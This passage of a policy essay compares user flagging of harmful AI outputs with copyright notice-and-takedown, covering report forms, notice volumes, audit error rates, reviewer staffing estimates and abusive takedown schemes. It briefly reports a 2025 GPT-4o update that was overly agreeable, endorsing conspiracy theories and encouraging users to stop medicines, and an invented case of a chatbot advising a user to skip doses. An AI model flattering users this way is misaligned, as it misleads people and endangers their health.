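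Ordinary users should not attempt these trials for every kind of flaw. Repeating the request for a sexualised picture creates more pictures of the victim, and repeating the agent's task could delete more data, so the developer's staff should run those trials in a controlled setting. Longpre and Appel also warn that broad terms of service can deter people from looking for flaws, and want companies to promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules in good faith.

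### A report about the medicine advice

An invented report shows where an ordinary user would struggle. The user reads advice in another company's health app, skips two doses of a medicine and then phones their doctor, who tells them to start taking it again.

| Detail | What the developer needs | What the user can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact model, version and mode | "The health app's chatbot" |
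| Access route | Whether the request came through the developer's website, an API (a connection for other software) or another company's product | The name of the app, but not of the model behind it |
| Time and place | When it happened, and the country whose law applies | Both |
| Conversation | Every message, plus any instructions the app added | Screenshots of the last two answers |
| Problem | What the chatbot said and what it should have said | "It told me to stop my tablets. My doctor says that was dangerous." |
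| Harm | Whether anyone acted on the answer | Two missed doses |
| Policy | The rule that the answer broke | Unknown |
| Repeat trials | The prompts, the number of attempts and the number of bad answers | One bad answer |

The user knows why the advice was dangerous but lacks most of the facts an engineer needs to find the cause. The missing messages are particularly important. If the user had mentioned an allergic reaction earlier, the advice might look different, and the app's hidden instructions might have told the model to be decisive.

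Companies could supply much of this information. If a user presses a report button in the model developer's own app, the developer should be able to link the flag to the conversation and the model version in its records. Developers asked Longpre and colleagues for something similar, such as an automatically generated link to the session. The 2025 template also fills in some fields automatically. A three-second button press could therefore produce a better report than a long e-mail, if the company keeps the records and the user agrees to share them.

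That solution works less well in the health app, because two companies hold different parts of the record. It doesn't work at all for the person accused of fraud who has only a colleague's screenshot.

### The cost of another required field

When a company can't fill in the details automatically, it has to decide how much to ask of the reporter. Each required field screens out some careless or empty reports, but it also deters some people with a real problem. Longpre and colleagues leave FLARE-AI's effect on reporting rates to future research, so nobody yet knows how many good reports a given field would deter.

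Suppose a form attracts 1,000 reports, of which 100 are useful. The developer then requires people to state the model version, and the total falls to 350, of which 50 are useful. One in seven reports is now useful, up from one in ten, but the developer receives half as many useful reports. That trade-off may be worthwhile if all 100 described the same common flaw, but if each described a different rare flaw, the developer has lost its only warning of 50 flaws.

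The people who give up are also unlikely to be a random sample. An elderly patient using a health app may not know that models have versions, so a question about the version number is more likely to deter that patient than a security researcher. Long forms may also be losing their screening effect, since a chatbot can now fill one in within seconds. There is therefore a strong case for requiring only a few answers and making the rest optional or automatic, even without good data on how many people abandon each kind of form.

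Copyright notices largely avoid this problem. In *I think a user is infringing my copyright or other intellectual property*, Anthropic asks for much the same details as those listed in section 512. The section 512 list is longer than the four compulsory fields on OpenAI's Bugcrowd form, but copyright owners know their own names and works, and they have the infringing copy's address once they find it. The host can open that address and see the same file.

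The closest equivalent for a chatbot is a link to a shared conversation, which lets the developer's staff read what the user read. They still have to run the model again, perhaps hundreds of times, to learn whether the next patient is likely to get the same advice.

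## How many notices arrive and who sends them

A developer can run a model hundreds of times to check each report about medical advice if ten arrive in a day, but not if a million do. Copyright notices to Google Search provide the longest record of how volume changes after a reporting channel opens to everyone.

### Growth at Google Search

Google received 62 requests to remove links from its search results in 2008, and by 2014 copyright holders were asking it to remove 345 million links a year, according to The Verge's *Google received more than 345 million link takedown requests last year* (2015). Part of the increase comes from senders putting more requests in each notice. *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) reports that the 441,370 notices Google received in 2012 contained over 54 million requests, or about 120 each.

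The number of links Google was asked to remove reached a billion in 2016 and began to decline around 2017, according to Slashdot's *Google Asked To Remove 10 Billion 'Pirate' Search Results*. By 2022 it was down to a few hundred million a year, which TorrentFreak (2022), a news site that covers piracy, attributed partly to Google ranking pirate sites lower in its results. The number then rose again, and Google processed more than five billion links in 2025, about 14 million a day, according to TorrentFreak's *A DMCA “Bot War”*.

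Google's public transparency report shows a total of 17.9 billion links reported for copyright infringement, but Google stopped updating it in early May 2026 and now updates only the raw data. Van der Sar counted 21.3 billion links in that data up to 28 November 2026, more than half of them reported since late 2024 (*Google’s Frozen DMCA Report Misses 3.4 Billion URLs, Raw Data Shows*). Of these, 5.25 billion were reported in 2026, or nearly 16 million a day.

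These totals are a poor measure of how much pirated material people can find. A third of the links reported between early May and late November 2026 were not in Google's search index. Google accepts such notices and blocks the addresses in advance, so a sender can report pages that have never appeared in its search results.

### Why notices became so cheap

Until the mid-2000s, people mostly looked for infringing copies and wrote notices by hand. Specialist firms then began to use software that searches the web for titles and artists' names and generates a notice when it finds a match. Pirate sites have automated too, and some copy their files to several addresses or change the links regularly, so the firms have to keep sending notices about the same film.

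Google also made notices easier to send by introducing a web form for search notices in 2011, and later by accepting bulk submissions and setting up a programme for trusted senders. Urban and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which automated sending pushes services to automate their processing, and easier processing encourages more sending. Google received 56,874 removal requests in one week of August 2011 and 6.5 million in one week of November 2013, according to Managing IP's *Google reveals 11,348% increase in copyright takedown requests* (2013).

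Some of the services that Urban and colleagues studied received more notices after introducing a web form, but others saw no significant change. The form probably matters most where senders already have the software and a reason to use it.

### A few firms send most of the notices

Urban and colleagues examined a random sample of 1,826 requests from the 108 million that the Lumen archive received over six months in 2013, nearly all of them about Google Search. Agents working for copyright owners sent 91.8% of the sample, and members of Google's trusted-sender programme sent 95.4%.

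A few senders still report most of the links. Link-Busters, a Dutch company that works for large book publishers, reported 3.2 billion links in 2025. Together with the next two senders, Rivendell and MG Premium, it accounted for roughly 80% of the year's total.

One company's software can therefore change the worldwide figures. Link-Busters reported about 10 million links on most days in late September 2026, but only 481 on 4 October. Google's monthly total fell from 551 million in September to 394 million in October, mostly because Link-Busters reported fewer links. Van der Sar could not establish the cause, but book piracy is unlikely to have fallen that much in a month.

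Individuals send far more notices than they used to, but their share of the total has shrunk. Between 2002 and 2005 they sent 92 notices to Google Search, about 18% of the total. In 2012 they sent 9,425, but these made up only 2% of the notices and 0.2% of the links. If an AI developer puts every flag in one queue, a patient reporting dangerous advice could end up behind a company's automated submissions. Karaganis and Urban (2015) explain in *The Rise of the Robo Notice* that some copyright services avoid this problem by sending individuals' notices to human reviewers first.

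### How volume changes the recipient

Urban and colleagues surveyed and interviewed nearly three dozen online services and notice senders. They sort the services into three groups:

- **DMCA Classic** services typically receive dozens or hundreds of notices a year, and their staff read them.
- **DMCA Auto** services receive tens of thousands or even millions. Software processes most of them, and staff review only the cases that it picks out.
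- **DMCA Plus** services do more than the law requires. They may filter uploads, let trusted companies delete material directly, or make private agreements with copyright owners.

Most of the 29 services that took part were in the Classic group. Only nine used any Auto or Plus measures, although those nine included some of the dominant companies in their fields. Most services had one to three full-time staff reviewing notices, and the largest team any of them disclosed had 30.

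A service usually leaves the Classic group because its staff can no longer read every notice. One service went from fewer than ten notices a month around 2009 to over a million requests a month by the time of the study. Ignoring a valid notice can expose a service to large damages, so when too many arrive to review, the safest response is to let software remove whatever they list. One service told the researchers, "At any real volume, the [notice and takedown] process, as written, is impossible."

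The service may then give its most reliable senders a faster route, and later let them delete files themselves. If notices keep coming, or copyright owners threaten to sue, it may start to filter uploads. Urban and colleagues suspect that Auto services tend to turn into Plus services, but they spoke to too few services to establish a trend.

Filters are expensive. Google suspended the advertising account of a music site, which the researchers call SoundLocker, because of notices from the US record industry's trade association. SoundLocker adopted a filter to satisfy the association, but dropped it in 2013 because it cost a third of the site's advertising revenue. Within a couple of months, Google was receiving up to 18,000 removal requests a week from the association about SoundLocker's pages, and it cancelled the account again. This story comes largely from SoundLocker's chief executive,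 but other small services also feared that they could not afford to become Plus services.

A service that receives many notices may refuse very few of them. Microsoft's search engine Bing received requests to remove 254.7 million links in the first half of 2026 and accepted 99.71% of them, according to Microsoft's *Copyright Content Removal Requests*. Wikipedia's parent organisation received 21 takedown requests in 2014 and rejected 76% of them. The two receive different kinds of notices, so the difference in refusal rates does not show how many of Bing's removals were wrong.

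Article 15 of the EU's DSA requires all but small firms to publish, at least once a year, how many notices they received and how many they processed by automated means. Section 512 has no such requirement. The DSA figures count notices, so they cannot be compared directly with counts of links. Methods can differ even within one company. Google's *EU DSA Report* warns that its mandatory figures may not be directly comparable with its voluntary reports on government requests.

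### Would flags about AI grow in the same way?

Book publishers pay Link-Busters because they think pirated copies cost them sales. A patient who gets dangerous advice from a chatbot earns nothing by reporting it and may never hear back. Most people in that position will probably close the window without reporting it, so a report button with no legal effect should attract far fewer reports per harmful output than copyright owners send per pirated book.

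That could change if a flag became a legal notice. If a law adopted Volokh's notice-and-blocking proposal, a reputation-management firm could ask every major chatbot about thousands of clients each day and send a notice whenever an answer contained a false claim. It would not have to wait for a client to come across the claim. Purnell's version excludes claims that the user asked for, but a false answer to a neutral question such as "Who is this person?" would probably still qualify.

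The number of notices therefore depends heavily on how much senders gain from them. The person falsely accused of fraud and a company that is losing contracts both have a reason to pay for monitoring, but the patient still does not. A legally binding system could receive millions of notices about reputations and relatively few about medical advice, even if the medical advice does more harm.

### AI-written reports about software

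Software can also make reporting easier for people who have only a little to gain from it. This has already happened to curl, a free data-transfer tool that many other products use. In the first half of 2025, its bug bounty program received about two reports a week, and about a fifth of them were AI-written junk. By early July, only about 5% of that year's reports had identified a real vulnerability.

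Curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, tried several remedies. He asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He banned people, but they could open new accounts. According to LWN, public shaming helped somewhat, but not enough. The project ended its bounty at the end of January 2026. *curl Removes Bug Bounties* notes that even then, Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections.

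The junk then largely disappeared, but the number of reports went up. Stenberg writes in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that by April reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. Almost all of them involved AI. Of these reports, 15–16% described confirmed vulnerabilities, and many of the rest described ordinary bugs. In a poll he calls unscientific, developers from more than 20 other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told him they had seen the same trend.

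At the early 2025 rate, curl would have received about 20 reports in ten weeks, including one genuine vulnerability. At twice that rate and 15% valid, it would receive 40 reports, including six genuine ones. That is much better for security, but the developers also have twice as many reports to read and six times as many vulnerabilities to fix, so better reports have not reduced their workload.

It is hard to say why the quality improved. Ending the bounty removed the reward for speculative reports, but AI tools were also getting better at finding faults, and the project changed how it received reports twice in two months. Other programmes have fared worse. ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped* links to a report that Google paused its open-source bounty because of automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid".

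Flags about AI outputs would be harder to check than reports about curl, whose developers can inspect the same code as the reporter. An AI-written flag could describe a conversation that never took place. A report button in the AI developer's app would also help with this, because a conversation attached automatically is much harder to fake than text pasted into a web form.

Duplicate reports are another complication, and Curl now receives detailed ones. In copyright, a second notice about a link that Google has already removed only wastes time, and about 8% of the links reported in 2025 were repeats. For AI, 500 people independently reporting the same medical advice would help a developer judge how common the problem is. The developer needs a way to distinguish these from 500 reports sent by one person's software, which would not help, and this is difficult if reporters are anonymous.

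### How many reviewers would it take?

Suppose an AI developer's products generate one billion outputs a day and users flag one in every thousand. The developer would receive one million flags a day. A reviewer who spends three minutes on each flag and works six hours a day can handle 120, so the developer would need about 8,300 reviewers.

The general formula is:

R = N × f × (1 − s) × m ÷ (60 × h)

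Here R is the number of reviewers on duty, N the number of outputs a day, f the share of outputs that people flag, s the share of flags that software settles, m the number of minutes per flag and h the number of working hours. The table keeps N at one billion, m at three and h at six, and varies f and s.

| Share of outputs flagged | Flags a day | Reviewers if software settles none | If software settles 90% | If software settles 99% |
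|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 | 83 | 8 | 1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 | 833 | 83 | 8 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 8,333 | 833 | 83 |
| 1 in 100 | 10,000,000 | 83,333 | 8,333 | 833 |

The flag rate is the most uncertain number, and the number of reviewers needed depends heavily on it. At one flag per 100,000 outputs, a large developer could easily have people read every flag. At one per hundred, it would need more than 83,000 reviewers on duty each day, which is implausible for almost any company. If each reviewer works five days out of seven, the developer must employ 40% more people than it needs on duty.

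Three minutes is optimistic for a serious complaint. It may be enough to recognise an obviously sexualised picture of a real person, but not to search court records for a fraud conviction or ask a doctor about a drug. At 15 minutes per flag, the estimate rises from 8,300 reviewers to nearly 42,000.

A developer that receives a million flags a day will almost certainly use software to settle most of them, as Google does with copyright notices. Software can fairly safely group flags about the same answer or discard empty forms, but letting it decide whether an answer is dangerous is riskier. If software settles 900,000 flags a day and gets 1% of them wrong, it makes 9,000 mistakes a day.

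## Mistaken notices

A flag can be wrong before any reviewer or software handles it. The best evidence on how often this happens comes from copyright, because researchers have compared thousands of copyright notices with the pages they targeted. The error rate depends heavily on who sent the notices and what counts as an error.

### Errors in automated notices

Urban and colleagues had law students check the 1,826 requests in their 2013 sample by hand. For each request, the students compared the work the sender named with the material at the address given, and looked for legal weaknesses in the claim. They followed a detailed handbook, and the researchers spot-checked their reviews.

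In 4.2% of the requests, the targeted material clearly did not match the copyrighted work. Often the sender's software had matched a common word. BPI, the British record industry's trade association, asked Google to remove a film called *The House of Usher* on behalf of the singer Usher, and a firm working for HBO confused an episode of *New Girl* with the series *Girls*. A request about Microsoft software linked to the 397th page of a site's search results, which listed an episode of *Lost* but nothing from Microsoft. If the same rate held across all 108 million requests, about 4.5 million had the wrong target.

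The students also found clear reasons to question 28.4% of the requests. The most common problem, in 10.6% of the sample, was an address that made the supposed infringement hard to find, usually because it led to a page listing many files. In 4.6%, the sender had not properly identified the copyrighted work. The students marked 7.3% as possible fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without permission for purposes such as criticism or teaching. Another 2.3% seemed to concern something other than copyright. *Takedown in two worlds* (Urban, Schofield and Karaganis, 2017), a peer-reviewed version of the audit, puts the questionable share at 31%.

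### Errors by individuals and small firms

The same researchers checked 1,732 requests to Google Image Search, where most senders were individuals or small businesses, and found 70.2% questionable. More than half of the sample came from one woman in Sweden, whom Urban and colleagues call Ella Miller. She used copyright notices to complain mainly about forum and blog posts that she considered defamatory, harassing or threatening. Without her requests, the questionable share falls to 36.8%.

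Only 2.9% of the remaining senders' requests failed to identify the material clearly. These senders were much more likely to misunderstand the law. About 15% of their requests raised doubts about whether copyright was the right basis, often because the sender appeared in a photograph and wanted privacy. Another 11.6% involved possible fair use, and more than half of these targeted news sites. One French theme park wanted an image removed because it showed the park's old branding.

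*Behind the Scenes of Online Copyright Enforcement* (Bar-Ziv and Elkin-Koren, 2018) found even more complaints of the wrong kind in Israel. Of 9,890 requests to Google Search about Israeli websites, from the same six months of 2013, 66% had nothing to do with copyright. Many resembled requests under Europe's "right to be forgotten", which lets people ask search engines to drop certain results about them. Google had a separate system for such requests, but only for Europeans, which may explain why people in Israel used the copyright form.

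One sender accounted for 65% of the Israeli sample, according to Erickson and Kretschmer, who reviewed the research on notice and takedown for CREATe, a copyright research centre. The 66% figure may therefore mostly reflect one sender's habits. Bar-Ziv and Elkin-Koren judged about 10% of Google's removals questionable, and about 5% of the whole sample probably did not infringe copyright.

People made similar mistakes before automation. Jennifer Urban and Laura Quilter coded all 876 notices that the Lumen archive received between January 2002 and August 2005, when people still wrote most notices individually. As Urban and colleagues recount, nearly 10% of those notices did not meet the legal requirements, and another 31% raised serious questions about the copyright claim itself.

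### What a form can and can't prevent

Auditors who check requests by hand can cover only a few thousand. Seng (2021), in *Copyrighting Copywrongs*, used software to look for simpler errors in about three million notices that Google received between 2011 and 2015. Nearly all had the required signatures and legal statements, but 5.5% contained at least one complaint that did not describe the copyrighted work, and 9.8% contained at least one that gave no address for the infringing material.

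Inexperienced senders caused few of the missing addresses. By 2015, 98% of the complaints without an address came from senders that Seng identified, from the volume of their notices, as members of Google's trusted-sender programme. BPI omitted the address from 6% of its complaints, but the Dutch anti-piracy group BREIN did so in only 0.2%, so senders could evidently avoid the problem. Some addresses may be missing because cautious senders deleted doubtful ones before submitting the notice and left the empty complaints behind.

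A form can block blank fields but can't easily screen out false answers. The share of notices with a missing description fell from 5.81% in 2014 to 0.048% in 2015, and Seng suggests that stricter submission rules may explain the drop. But NBCUniversal named one of its own employees as the copyright owner in 169 notices covering 132,299 requests, and Google rejected only 2.4% of those requests. Senders also submitted 2.74 million requests about file-sharing sites, such as Megaupload, that had closed or stopped sharing files at least 90 days earlier.

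AI developers should expect the same from their own forms. If a form requires the model's name, more reports will include it, but some users will guess it.

### The dispute over the audits

The press widely reported the finding that almost 30% of requests were questionable, and supporters of copyright owners objected. *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection*, a 2016 blog post from Nova Southeastern University, sets out the main complaints. Google helped pay for the research, although Urban and colleagues state that no funder directed it or reviewed the results before publication. The audit covered almost only notices to Google, and it counted clerical errors along with more serious ones. The post also argues that the researchers were too generous about fair use, since a cover version of a song needs a licence and a remix usually needs permission.

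The researchers accept some of this. They warn against applying the results to other services, because Google received 99.4% of the notices in their data. They also did not fully analyze fair use for any request. But removing every possible fair use case would still leave at least 21.1% of the automated requests questionable. Many of these led to a long list of files that may well have included an infringing copy. The 28.4% figure is therefore better evidence of how many requests needed human review than of how many were wrong.

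The blog post is less convincing when it cites Google's report that the company complied with about 97% of requests. That figure measures how often Google accepted requests, and Google also accepted nearly all the requests in which NBCUniversal named the wrong owner.

Seng also argues that the audit overstates the error rate, because the students checked the pages months after the notices, when many pirated copies had disappeared and lawful pages were more likely to survive. This would be right if the researchers had calculated the rate only from surviving pages. But they also counted the 26% of requests whose material they could not examine, and presumed those valid unless something else suggested a problem. The missing pages could therefore lower the measured error rate but not raise it. Pages that had changed since the notice are a bigger worry, because a correct request might then look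 like a mismatch.

Most of these objections don't apply to the 4.2% mismatch rate, because telling *New Girl* from *Girls* requires no judgement about fair use. The figure is more than a decade old, though, and Erickson and Kretschmer think accuracy has improved since Google introduced structured forms and its trusted-sender programme. Errors of this kind still occur. Pixel Envy's *Automated Copyright Takedown Requests Are the Bane of the Civilized Web* describes a 404 Media investigation into firms that send automated requests for OnlyFans performers and have caused Google to drop unrelated pages from its search results.

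### How these errors would appear in flags about AI

Most of the errors the audits found involve the wrong target, the wrong rule or an overlooked defence. All of them could occur in flags on AI outputs, though some would matter less.

A flag has the wrong target if it goes to a company whose model did not produce the output. A user who receives dangerous advice from a health app might report it to OpenAI because the app looks like ChatGPT, even though it runs on another company's model. A flag might also concern a model version that the developer has withdrawn, much like a notice about the defunct site Megaupload. Such a flag could still be useful, because the new version may have the same flaw.

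Flagging an output under the wrong rule should usually do little harm because the developer can move the flag to the right category, whereas a defamation complaint has no force as a copyright notice. Mislabeling becomes a serious problem when only one category gets a quick or binding response. If a law set a deadline for answering complaints about false statements but not those about dangerous advice, people reporting dangerous advice would have a good reason to call it a false statement. The Israeli requests suggest that many would do so.

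The closest equivalent to fair use is context that makes an alarming output acceptable. For example, a screenshot may show a chatbot telling a patient to stop taking a tablet at once, but leave out the patient's earlier message that their throat began to swell after the first dose. Similarly, a chatbot's accusation of fraud may be true, or it may be part of a short story that the user requested.

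Flags about models can also go wrong in ways that copyright notices rarely do. Sometimes nobody can reproduce the reported output. The model may produce it very rarely, the developer may have changed the model since, or the conversation may never have taken place. The developer can often check its records to see whether the output occurred, but a few good answers in repeated trials do not show that the flag was mistaken.

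The other problem is that users may flag true or harmless answers because they dislike them. A man convicted of fraud may flag an accurate summary of his case, and someone else may flag a chatbot for saying their business plan will probably fail. ChatGPT's reporting route makes this more likely because it begins with the same thumbs-down that people use for answers they don't like. A developer that treated every dislike as evidence of harm could end up training its model to agree with everyone, which is itself dangerous.

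### What ordinary users notice

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, without recognising that it was too agreeable. Users exposed the problem, and *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) describes how they complained online that the updated model endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged users to stop taking their medicines. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later.

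Users can find faults like this because they bring knowledge that a developer's testers may lack. A nurse knows how a hospital writes down doses, and a speaker of a minority language knows which phrase is an insult. Dai and colleagues discuss a 2021 study in which Shen and other researchers call this "everyday algorithm auditing". People notice something odd in a system they use and post about it, and others check whether the same thing happens to them. Dai and colleagues also review other studies, which found that users' feedback revealed groups of related problems, including some nobody had previously identified.

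Those studies also found meaningful disagreement among users, which makes it harder to count mistaken flags about bias or offensive language. If only one of several readers recognises a slur in a joke, a reviewer who sides with the majority could dismiss the one person who understood it.

There is good evidence that ordinary users can detect real faults, but much less evidence of how often they are right. Most of the research consists of small case studies, and Shen's team worked from cases that had already attracted attention on social media, which excludes most of the complaints that came to nothing. A fault that affects everyone and makes a funny screenshot is also much more likely to spread than one that affects a few patients with a rare disease. Some of the GPT-4o posts came from people trying to provoke the model, so they showed what it could do but not how often ordinary users would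 see it.

Dai and colleagues propose collecting many reports about the same system and looking for patterns, rather than treating one bad experience as proof of a fault. This approach makes sense because when harms are rare, many reports can be mistaken even if users are fairly good at recognising danger.

### Why most flags could be mistaken

Suppose one output in 10,000 is seriously harmful. Users flag 20% of harmful outputs and only 0.1% of harmless ones. A million outputs would then produce these results:

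- 100 outputs are harmful, and users flag 20 of them.
- 999,900 outputs are harmless, and users flag about 1,000 of them.

Only 20 of the 1,020 flags are correct, or about 2%. The general formula is:

Share correct = p × t ÷ (p × t + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the share of outputs that are harmful, t the share of harmful outputs that users flag, and f the share of harmless outputs they flag. The rates in the example are invented, since nobody has published good estimates for chatbots. Users in the example are 200 times as likely to flag a harmful output as a harmless one, but most of their flags are still mistaken because harmless outputs are so much more common.

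Copyright senders limit mistaken notices by searching where piracy is common. Over two-thirds of the automated requests that Urban and colleagues checked concerned file-sharing or file-search sites, where a matching film title is fairly good evidence of an illegal copy. Chatbot users flag outputs they come across in ordinary conversations, so a 4% mismatch rate for copyright notices is a poor guide to the error rate for AI flags.

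Small changes in how often people flag harmless outputs greatly affect the result. If the rate fell from 0.1% to 0.01%, there would be about 100 mistaken flags instead of 1,000, and 17% of all flags would be correct. Separating "I don't like this answer" from "this answer could hurt someone" might achieve part of that reduction, but it might also discourage some people from submitting correct flags.

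A second check can help more. Suppose a reviewer accepts 90% of correct flags and 5% of mistaken ones. The table shows what happens to the original 1,020 flags if one reviewer checks them, and if a second, equally accurate reviewer independently checks the ones the first accepted.

| Stage | Correct flags | Mistaken flags | Share correct |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All flags | 20 | 1,000 | 2% |
| After one check | 18 | 50 | 26% |
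| After two checks | 16 | 2 or 3 | 87% |

At three minutes per flag, the first check takes 51 hours. The second covers only 68 flags, so it takes less than four hours. Together they lose about four of the 20 correct flags, and neither catches the 80 harmful outputs that users never flagged. A developer therefore can't treat a lack of flags as evidence that a model is safe.

Repeated flags can also help. If two people saw each of a million different answers and decided independently whether to flag it, both would flag about four of the 100 harmful answers, but only about one of the 999,900 harmless ones. Four out of five answers with two flags would therefore be harmful. But a developer that waited for two flags before acting would miss the other 96 harmful answers.

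The number of people who saw the answer matters too. If 1,000 people see the same harmless answer, they will send one mistaken flag on average, with about a 26% chance of two or more. A harmful answer seen by 1,000 people would attract about 200 flags. The developer should therefore compare the number of flags with the number of views. It can usually count the views, though an outside body usually can't.

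Counting flags works only if people make their mistakes independently. Fifty people who distrust vaccines may all flag the same accurate answer about them. The number of flags would make the answer look dangerous, but checking it against the medical evidence would show that it is accurate.

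## Notices sent to silence critics, harm rivals or steer a model

Someone who distrusts vaccines may sincerely believe that an accurate answer about them is dangerous. Other people know their complaint is false, or don't care whether it is true, and send it because they want something removed. People have long sent such notices under copyright law, and some of their methods would work just as well on AI developers.

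### Copied articles with false dates

A copyright notice must name an original work, so a person who wants to bury a critical article may create a fake original. They post a backdated copy of the article on another website and tell Google that the real article was copied from it. Shreya Tewari, a researcher at Lumen, studied nearly 34,000 notices linked to this technique, according to Techdirt's *Copyright As Censorship* (2022).

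According to Harvard Law School, the *Wall Street Journal* found hundreds of cases of misused takedown notices in 2020. In one, someone took over a Colorado woman's abandoned blog and added backdated posts in Russian about a businessman with alleged ties to organised crime. A notice then cited those posts as the original version of a Ukrainian news outlet's investigation into him. Google restored 52,000 links after the newspaper shared its findings.

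Comparing the two pages catches many careless notices but often misses backdating, because the reviewer finds the same text on both pages and an earlier date on the fake. The law students who audited notices for Urban and colleagues would have seen a perfect match, so audits of mistaken notices probably miss much of this fraud.

Some firms send such notices for paying clients. *Dark Ops Undercovered*, by Qurium, a group that helps protect independent media online, describes how the reputation-management company Eliminalia falsely registered itself as the owner of articles it wanted removed. Qurium reviewed 78 of the targeted articles that were still available. Half concerned business or financial corruption, and many of those cases had ended in a court sentence.

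Other senders make little effort to make their claims believable. In June 2026, a sender calling itself DRF Corporation told Google that a Press Gazette article criticising a casino marketing company was copied from a Reddit post. The post was about an unrelated subject, but Google immediately removed the article from its search results for a few days. *US copyright law has been weaponised to silence reporting around the world* (Waugh, 2026) reports that Google never told Press Gazette about the removal and that DRF had filed more than 10,000 requests.

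Google told Press Gazette that the vast majority of its copyright removals come from senders with a record of valid requests, which is probably true. But at the 2025 rate of about 14 million links a day, if one link in 10,000 were targeted fraudulently, that would still be 1,400 links a day.

### Rivals, ransom and repeated reports

Google sued two men in Vietnam, Nguyen Van Duc and Pham Van Thien, in November 2023. It accused them of creating at least 65 Google accounts and using them to file false notices against more than 117,000 web addresses, apparently to hide competitors who sold similar T-shirts (Techdirt, *Vietnamese Duo Hit With Injunction After 117,000 Bogus DMCA Claims*, 2024). Google says in *Taking legal action to protect users of AI and small businesses* that the fraud removed over 100,000 businesses' websites and cost them millions of dollars. The number of businesses may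 be lower, because one shop can have many web addresses.

The men never responded to the lawsuit. In September 2024, a judge granted Google a default judgment and ordered them to stop. Google had not asked for money, according to TorrentFreak's *Google Requests Default Judgment Against DMCA Scammers*. An order to stop may therefore be the worst outcome for anyone considering the same scheme.

People can also use false notices for blackmail, because YouTube may close an account after three copyright complaints. YouTube accused Christopher Brady of filing false claims against three well-known Minecraft streamers and then demanding $150 to $300 through PayPal, or less in bitcoin. According to Engadget (2019), he threatened a third claim if they refused. Brady later agreed to pay $25,000 and apologised publicly (TorrentFreak, *YouTube Settles Lawsuit With Alleged DMCA Extortion Scammer for $25,000*).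 A streamer who earns a living from the channel may reasonably decide to pay $150 rather than dispute the claims.

Repeated reports can wear down activists and journalists in a similar way. The campaign group Access Now says that repressive governments in Nicaragua, Ecuador and Tanzania have used false copyright notices against them. Nicaraguan media outlets temporarily lost videos of speeches by President Daniel Ortega after receiving notices for publishing them. Waugh also found dozens of freelancers on the marketplace Fiverr selling takedown services for as little as €20 a request, including one that advertised "Mass report". These senders used copyright forms, but a government's supporters could do much the same with a social network's ordinary report button, particularly if its software treats many complaints as proof of a violation.

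### Why section 512(f) deters so few people

Victims can sue under section 512(f) only if the sender *knowingly* misrepresented something, but the first successful case still made the section look like a serious threat to senders. In 2003, the electronic voting machine maker Diebold sent dozens of letters to internet providers that hosted or linked to leaked internal emails about flaws in its machines. One provider, the non-profit Online Policy Group, refused to remove the material and joined two students in suing Diebold.

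The court ruled against Diebold in 2004. It found that parts of the email archive were so clearly fair use that no reasonable copyright holder could have thought otherwise, as the Digital Media Law Project explains. Diebold had also never sued anyone for infringement, which suggested to the judge that it wanted to suppress embarrassing material. Diebold paid $125,000 in damages and fees, according to *False Accusation of Infringement Results in Hefty Payment of Legal Fees, Damages* by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), the digital rights group that represented the plaintiffs.

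Later that year, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, made such cases much harder to win. In *Rossi v. Motion Picture Association of America*, it held that a sender is not liable for an honest mistake, even an unreasonable one. The victim has to prove what the sender actually believed.

The same court applied this test to a home video. In 2007, Stephanie Lenz posted 29 seconds of her children dancing in the kitchen to a Prince song. An assistant at Universal Music, who searched YouTube for Prince's music every day, included her video in a notice listing more than 200 videos. Universal's written guidelines did not mention fair use. YouTube removed the video in June and restored it in mid-July, and Lenz sued.

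In *Lenz v. Universal Music* (2015), the Ninth Circuit held that copyright owners must consider fair use before sending a notice, and that the victim of a wrongful notice can recover nominal damages without proving a financial loss. But a court can't overrule an owner's honest belief that a video is not fair use, however poor the reasoning. A victim can also win by proving wilful blindness, which means the sender thought fair use was highly probable and deliberately avoided finding out.

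Judge Milan Smith, dissenting in part, argued that a sender who knows it has not considered fair use also knows that it has no basis for its claim, and that this should be enough for liability. His approach would probably make many senders of automated notices liable. There are also reasons for the majority's rule. Copyright owners who send millions of notices will make some honest mistakes, and Congress could have written a reasonableness test into the law if it had wanted one. But the rule gives senders little reason to learn what fair use means, as the EFF, which represented Lenz, complained when the case settled after ten years.

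Channel 781, a group of volunteer journalists in Waltham, Massachusetts, posted clips of city government meetings that the local public-access station had recorded. The station sent YouTube notices about 15 of the clips in September 2023, and YouTube disabled the whole channel days before a local election. Before sending the notices, someone at the station had read an email about fair use and watched a YouTube video on the subject. In August 2026, a judge held that this was enough, even if the analysis was poor, and that an alleged motive of censorship would not matter (Eric Goldman's *A 512(f) Case Survived a Motion to Dismiss. Guess What Happened Next*). The station did own the recordings, and the clips contained no commentary, so its belief that they infringed may well have been sincere. The EFF plans to appeal (Gedlu, 2026, *Court Rules Against Citizen Journalists in DMCA Takedown Case*).

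Few victims win section 512(f) cases. Goldman found at least 25 cases that mentioned the section between January 2017 and April 2019, and knew of none in which the victim won on the merits. He could recall only two final rulings for victims in the law's first 21 years, according to *How Have Section 512(f) Cases Fared Since 2017?* (2019). Victims have won more since, including a trial victory that an appeals court upheld, but most wins are default judgments against defendants who never appeared in court (*Does 512(f) Apply Differently to Counternotices Compared to Takedown Notices?* (2026)).

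| Case | How it ended | Payment |
|---|---|---:|
| Online Policy Group v. Diebold | Court ruling, then settlement | $125,000 |
| Automattic v. Steiner | Default judgment | About $25,000 |
| YouTube v. Brady | Settlement | $25,000 |
| Google v. Nguyen | Default judgment | None requested |
| Bungie v. Minor | Agreed judgment | $8.1 million |
| Doeman Music Group v. George | Default judgment recommended by a magistrate | About $19,000 |
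| Pandvil v. Pino | Default judgment | $501,000, plus $10,000 in fees and costs |

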